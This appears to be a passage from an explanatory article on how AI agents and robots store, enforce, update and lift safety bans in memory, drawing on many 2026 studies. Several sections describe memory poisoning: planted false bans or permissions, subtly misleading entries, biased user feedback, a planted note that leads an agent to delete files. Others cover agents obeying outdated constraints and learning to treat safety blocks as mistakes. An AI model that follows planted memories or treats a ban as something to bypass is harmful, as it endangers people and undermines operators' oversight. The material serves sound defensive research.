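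An entry that names only the blocked action is therefore too narrow. If the office agent's memory contains "do not email the salary list to the courier", the entry covers one action and leaves the task's goal unchanged. The entry "Salary data must not reach anyone outside the company" covers every route, including ones nobody has thought of. The robot on the ramp had the same problem. Its table blocked steering left in $s_3$, but it crashed by steering right.

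Outcomes are harder to block than actions, because code can detect a tool call but often cannot predict its consequences. Enforcing an entry about an outcome therefore usually depends on the judgement of the agent or its guard. Code can block an outcome at a step that every route to it must pass through. For example, an agent that arranges deliveries does not need the salary list, and if it has no access to the list, it cannot send it to anyone. This restriction also blocks any legitimate task that does require the list.

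SHE's entries for the note-taking app combine these approaches. They name acquiring an app on the user's device as the outcome to prevent, and the harness blocks the tool calls that would cause it. SHE's system prompt also instructs the agent not to retry a blocked action through another tool or route. This instruction is only advice, and its separate effect is unknown because Qu and colleagues tested the prompt only as a whole.

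The entries also leave the agent something useful to do, since it may still recommend an app and point to the official store. Zhao and colleagues' robot could likewise propose a new command after one was blocked, and it drove around the vase. An entry for the salary list could direct the agent to send the courier only the delivery address, or to ask a member of staff.

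## Wrong, outdated and planted entries

A correct entry can become wrong without any change to the memory. Suppose the delivery robot's wheel breaks through the rotten deck of a footbridge on its route, and the robot records the bridge as forbidden. A crew repairs the deck 45 days later, but the robot still takes the detour. Because it never drives onto the bridge, it never makes the safe crossing that would contradict the entry, and the entry stays wrong for the remaining 320 days of the first year.

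Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, in which a mistaken belief persists because it leads people to avoid the experience that would correct it. A child who touches a hot stove once and then keeps away won't find out when it has cooled. People who overrate an option discover the mistake because they keep trying it, but those who underrate it avoid it and stay wrong.

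The effect occurs even without a complete ban. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. The option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. If a bad start ends the trials, as a ban would, Denrell's formula gives an average estimate of −0.235.

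Maps can lock in errors in the same way. *ERA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a robot navigation system's depth sensor with depth estimates from camera images. The estimates were off by only about 10% on average, but the map kept every false obstacle. These obstacles closed off passages until the robot had nowhere left to explore, so it stopped before it could reach a place where the mistake was visible. Its success rate at finding objects fell from 68.2% to 10.8%. *ERA* then let later views erase obstacles and kept the robot moving when the map showed nothing new to explore. Success rose to 61.7% with the same depth estimates, so most of the loss occurred because the system couldn't correct its errors.

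### A prohibition or a learned restraint

*Alignment by Socialization* compares fixed bans with learned ones in a mathematical model. Copies of an agent repeatedly face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule, such as whether to share a confidential document. Each time, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and the copies that took the other one disappear. *Alignment by Socialization* lets a learning agent count how often each action was right. The count starts with $\alpha$ imaginary cases in favour of the task and $\beta$ in favour of the rule. If the rule has been right in all $n$ cases so far, the agent breaks it in the next case with probability

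$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this probability is 1/2 at first and 1/102, or about 1%, after 100 cases. Over 139 cases, the agent breaks the rule about 4.5 times on average and has a 1 in 140 chance of never breaking it. Raising $\beta$ to 10,000 cuts the expected number of violations to 0.014, but only a prohibition, which corresponds to infinite $\beta$, reduces it to zero.

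Now suppose the rule is wrong in 5% of cases. The prohibition never adapts, and the agent with $\beta = 10{,}000$ adapts very slowly. After 1,000 cases, about 50 of which contradicted the rule, that agent would take the other action with probability 51/11,001, or about 0.5%. In the model, a group of 100 copies survives 139 such cases with probability 0.92 if $\beta = 1$, but 0.001 if $\beta = 10{,}000$ or if the rule is a prohibition.

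These survival figures depend on the harsh assumption that a copy disappears after a wrong refusal, whereas a robot that takes a needless detour only loses a few minutes. *Alignment by Socialization* also shows that if copies can partly survive a wrong refusal, always following the rule can be the best policy even when the rule is occasionally wrong. The model also makes learning too easy, because the agent finds out which action was right whichever one it took. The robot could learn about the bridge only by driving onto it and risking another fall.

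A designer can also start the agent with 99% confidence that the rule has no exceptions and let it learn normally if it meets one. This agent breaks a correct rule only 0.010 times on average in 139 cases, and a single exception ends its confidence that there are none. But false evidence can overturn the rule just as easily. If the agent moves to an environment that rewards only the task after 100 cases in which the rule was right, it is more likely than not to break the rule within 12 cases, compared with about 119 for the agent with $\beta = 10{,}000$.

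### Constraints that agents don't recheck

Language-model agents can often look up the record behind a stored rule, which should make outdated rules easy to find. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether agents look. An agent inherits six one-line memories about a business and may check the source records of two. According to one memory, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. That ban has since been withdrawn in a newer record, but the memory still contains it. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

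Six models followed the outdated constraint in 77.3% of episodes, and in 74.7% when Nakayashiki repeated the test with new wording. The rate was also 74.7% in a second scenario, about choosing a supplier. Ten other models followed the outdated constraint in about 63% of episodes.

The agents seldom looked at the record that would have corrected them. In the first run, they checked the source of the constraint about 20% of the time, compared with 67% when the same memory contained no prohibition. In that run, agents followed the newer record in all 32 cases where they saw it, but made the decision it supported in only 2 of the other 118.

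Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the outdated constraint. Decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, and from 92 to 247 out of 250 for the ten further models. This intervention requires knowing which memory is outdated, so it measures the size of the problem but is not a practical remedy. A more practical intervention was a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options under consideration. With it, decisions in line with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150.

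That result probably overstates how well the rule works. Only three memories in that test stated constraints, so an agent that checked two of them at random would find the outdated one two times in three. Showing the agents the date of the latest record behind each memory did not help, but more checks did. Agents looked up the constraint in 17.0% of episodes with two checks and 88.7% with four.

Nakayashiki constructed both scenarios around business decisions, where wrongly lifting a ban costs money but doesn't injure anyone. The study also doesn't measure how often stored constraints go out of date in practice. Still, the one-sentence rule suits a safety memory, because a ban does no harm until it blocks something the agent has reason to do. The delivery robot would check the bridge entry before taking a long detour, but wouldn't check entries for places it never goes.

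Outdated permissions also cause problems. In *MemTransfer* (2026), agents remembered a route that had since become blocked. Those that tried to follow it completed the task only about 30% of the time, even with a full record of earlier trips.

### Rewriting and growth

A memory can also become wrong because a language model keeps revising its lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

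Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of updating the memory on a longer stream of puzzles.

| Way of updating the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

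Deleting lessons helped, but editing them did harm, partly because rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a household simulation, lessons from one type of task misled the agent on a similar task with an extra cleaning step. A safety memory could lose its conditions in the same way, so that "do not cross the footbridge while the deck is broken" becomes "do not cross the footbridge" and later "avoid bridges". The experiments measured task success, so applying the result to safety memories is an extrapolation. More capable models have the same problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its task success rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68%.

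Operators should therefore keep the original accident report alongside any rule derived from it. But keeping everything in one store that the agent searches freely is also risky. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested office assistants whose memories filled up with ordinary correspondence, none of it planted by an attacker. They asked the same questions at different memory sizes, then again without memory. They counted a violation only if the unsafe content came from the agent's memory and the agent was safe without it.

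Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. Designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50% on the two synthetic data sets, while a design that used only recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. The test questions were chosen because they had caused trouble before, so these rates overstate the risk in ordinary use. In one failure, the agent used an old postcode from memory although the current email thread contained a correction. In another, a summary merged severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

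Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents with access to files and passwords. When they added as many as 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless notes to the memory, violations rose in all seven combinations of model and software. None of the agents noticed it was acting unsafely. Keeping safety entries in a small, separate store should reduce this risk, though the study didn't test it.

### Planted entries

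An attacker who can write to the memory can deny service by adding a false ban. If every robot in a fleet consults the same table, one invented accident on the only route to the post room stops all deliveries there. The attacker can also remove protection by adding a false permission, for example by recording that the stairs now have a barrier.

Whether it is easier to plant a false permission or a false ban depends on how the memory resolves conflicts between entries. If bans override permissions, a planted permission can't cancel an existing ban, but a new permission can't cancel a planted ban either, so an operator has to remove the planted ban. The attacker may not need direct access to the memory, because many agents write memories from emails, web pages or user feedback.

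*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading memories affect safety in areas such as health and finance. Most of the planted entries were largely accurate but left out a warning or stated a conclusion too broadly, which makes them hard to filter out. One of the models, Qwen3-235B, gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the questions. A safety instruction in the prompt lowered this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories lowered it to 20.4%. The same measures hardly helped in tasks that required tools, where the rate of unsafe results fell from 77.1% to 74.7% with the instruction and to 69.5% after adding the correction tool.

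Biased feedback made the agent unsafe more often. Xie and colleagues simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, and stored their feedback with the agent's answers. By the third round of the tool tasks, the agent was unsafe in 90.4% of cases, compared with 83.1% without the feedback. Such users aren't trying to attack the memory, but their feedback has a similar effect to a permission planted by an attacker.

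### Expiry and exceptions

The simplest remedy for an outdated ban is a time limit. Tabu search, an optimisation method Fred Glover introduced in 1986, uses time-limited bans. It improves a solution in small steps, for example by swapping two stops on a delivery tour, and keeps a list of recent solutions or changes that it may not return to. Each entry stays on the list for a limited number of steps, called its tenure. An aspiration rule allows a forbidden step in some cases, usually when it would produce a better solution than any found so far.

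Tabu lists make a search more efficient by keeping it from going in circles. If an entry expires too early, the search wastes some computing time, but a robot whose ban expires too early may fall through the bridge. The usual aspiration rule, which overrides a ban when the expected result is good enough, is also a poor fit for the robot, because a large reward for crossing is no evidence that the deck will hold. Exceptions to the robot's ban should depend on evidence about safety, such as a signed repair order.

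The next table compares four rules over the first year after a fall. The robot tries the forbidden move on the day its ban ends, and each new fall starts a new ban. The last column applies the same rules to a staircase, which never becomes safe.

| Rule | Days the repaired bridge stays blocked | Repeat falls at the bridge | Repeat falls at the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 320 | 0 | 0 |
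| 30-day ban | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| 30-day ban that doubles after each fall | 45 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent ban with a perfect inspection every 30 days | 15 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed term, the bans on the bridge and the stairs last equally long, although only one of them can be repaired. Doubling the term after each fall cuts the number of repeat falls at the stairs over ten years from 121 to 6. Inspections avoid the falls altogether, so the end of a ban's term should trigger an inspection, and the ban should stay in force until the inspection is done.

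Robots can do some inspections while they travel. The exploration system in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) rechecks connections marked as blocked whenever its planner has spare time, usually while the robot is following a path. In *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (Nardi and Stachniss, 2019), an office robot learns patterns in which passages are blocked. It can then predict whether a passage it hasn't seen is open, and it considers how much a new observation would teach it when planning routes. Both systems deal with obstacles that sensors can detect, but a rotten deck may look sound.

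Real inspections also make mistakes. Suppose an inspection wrongly approves a dangerous place 1% of the time. With 50 permanent hazards, each inspected monthly, there would be 600 inspections and about six false approvals a year. Requiring two independent inspections to agree would reduce this to about one false approval every 17 years, but two inspections with the same camera from the same spot are hardly independent.

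### Evidence for lifting a ban

*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that remembers where it has seen objects. When the robot failed to find a remembered object, it often failed again from nearby positions, even though the object was still there. The system therefore treats repeated failures as one piece of evidence unless the robot has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees between them.

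After one such failure, the memory becomes "suspect", and after a second it becomes "dormant". Either way, the robot stops navigating by the memory but keeps the record, and a clear sighting of the object restores it to use. A lifted ban could likewise be kept but not enforced. If the robot later fell through the bridge again, the old entry would return, and the operator would correctly count a repeat violation.

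The standards for adding and lifting a ban can differ. In ERA, each map cell has a score $e$ between $-E$ and $E$, and a positive score means that the cell is blocked. Each observation changes the score by the rule

$$e \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(E,\ \max(0,e)+\delta) & \text{if the camera detects an obstacle,}\\ \max(-E,\ e-\delta) & \text{if it sees free space.} \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = E/2$, a single sighting of an obstacle blocks a cell, however often the cell looked free before. One view of free space then clears it, or two if the score has reached its maximum. Huang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to entries made when the robot bumps into something. Camera views can't clear these entries, so the robot has to pass through the place to clear them.

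Quick clearing works for camera errors because a mistake causes only a low-speed bump. The bridge needs something closer to the stricter standard. The robot can't safely meet that standard by driving across, but the maintenance crew could meet it with a load test.

### Sources, tests and reviewers

An operator can judge an entry much more easily if the memory records where it came from. The safety memory of Qu and colleagues stores each entry's confidence, its status and the episodes behind it. If one accident report turns out to be false, the operator can find every entry based on it. But the source may be wrong, or agents may not use it. Nakayashiki's agents had correct links to their sources but mostly ignored them.

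Re-testing in simulation can show whether an entry causes harm. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the stored lesson and once with a version whose instructions have been neutralised. In one example, a planted note defines routine cleanup as clearing the whole workspace. The agent deletes files it should have kept when it uses the resulting lesson, but not when it uses the neutral version. *ExpGuard* uses these comparisons to train a model that estimates each lesson's risk when the agent retrieves it. A language model then rewrites risky lessons, and the system checks each rewrite before the agent uses it.

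To test a ban, the operator would run the robot in a simulator with and without the entry and see whether it falls. But if the simulated deck were sound, the test would support lifting the ban before the real deck was repaired, and if it were broken, the test would support keeping the ban even after the repair.

An agent can also look for evidence just before it acts. The system in *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) lists the situations that fit the available evidence, such as "the deck is still broken" and "the crew has repaired it". It permits an action only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise it runs a low-risk check, such as a permission lookup or a dry run, and if the doubt remains, it waits or asks a human.

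In a simple simulation with outdated, conflicting and planted memories, an agent that assumed the most plausible situation was the true one acted unsafely in 41.2% of episodes. An agent using SafeCommit did so in 2.6% and made about one check every two episodes. SafeCommit without the checks was equally safe but declined to act in 52.8% of episodes. The simulation always included the true situation among the candidates. A real agent might miss it, and the guarantee weakens by the probability that this happens.

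Some systems let a language model correct the entries. Choi and colleagues' memory system can delete an entry that misled the guard. This is quick, but it could remove a correct ban if the verdict on the case was wrong. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses a more careful method, which collects safe runs that a rule wrongly flagged and unsafe runs that it missed, proposes changes to the rule, and tests them before adopting one. As with a new classifier, the tests should include past accidents.

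Cheng and colleagues instruct their memory-writing model not to treat a block as proof that the guard was too strict. The model must look at the original request, the agent's authorisation and what the tools returned, and it must never store a lesson that teaches the agent to bypass a safety mechanism. Without such rules, an agent rewarded for fast deliveries could come to treat every ban that slows it down as a mistake.

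Human reviewers can get evidence that no sensor provides, for example by calling the repair crew. Their time is limited, so they should start with the bans that cause the longest detours. An attacker could still send more false reports than the reviewers can check, or enough matching reports to pass an automatic filter such as LiSA's confidence gate.

Requiring little evidence to add a ban and a lot to lift one protects against accidents but makes false bans easy to plant. Making new bans temporary until they are confirmed would reduce this problem. The first report of a fall at the bridge would close it at once, and a reviewer would have a few days to confirm the report from the robot's sensor log or a photograph of the deck. A confirmed ban would stay in force until an inspection cleared the bridge. An unconfirmed ban would lapse, so a slow reviewer could let an unsafe bridge reopen.
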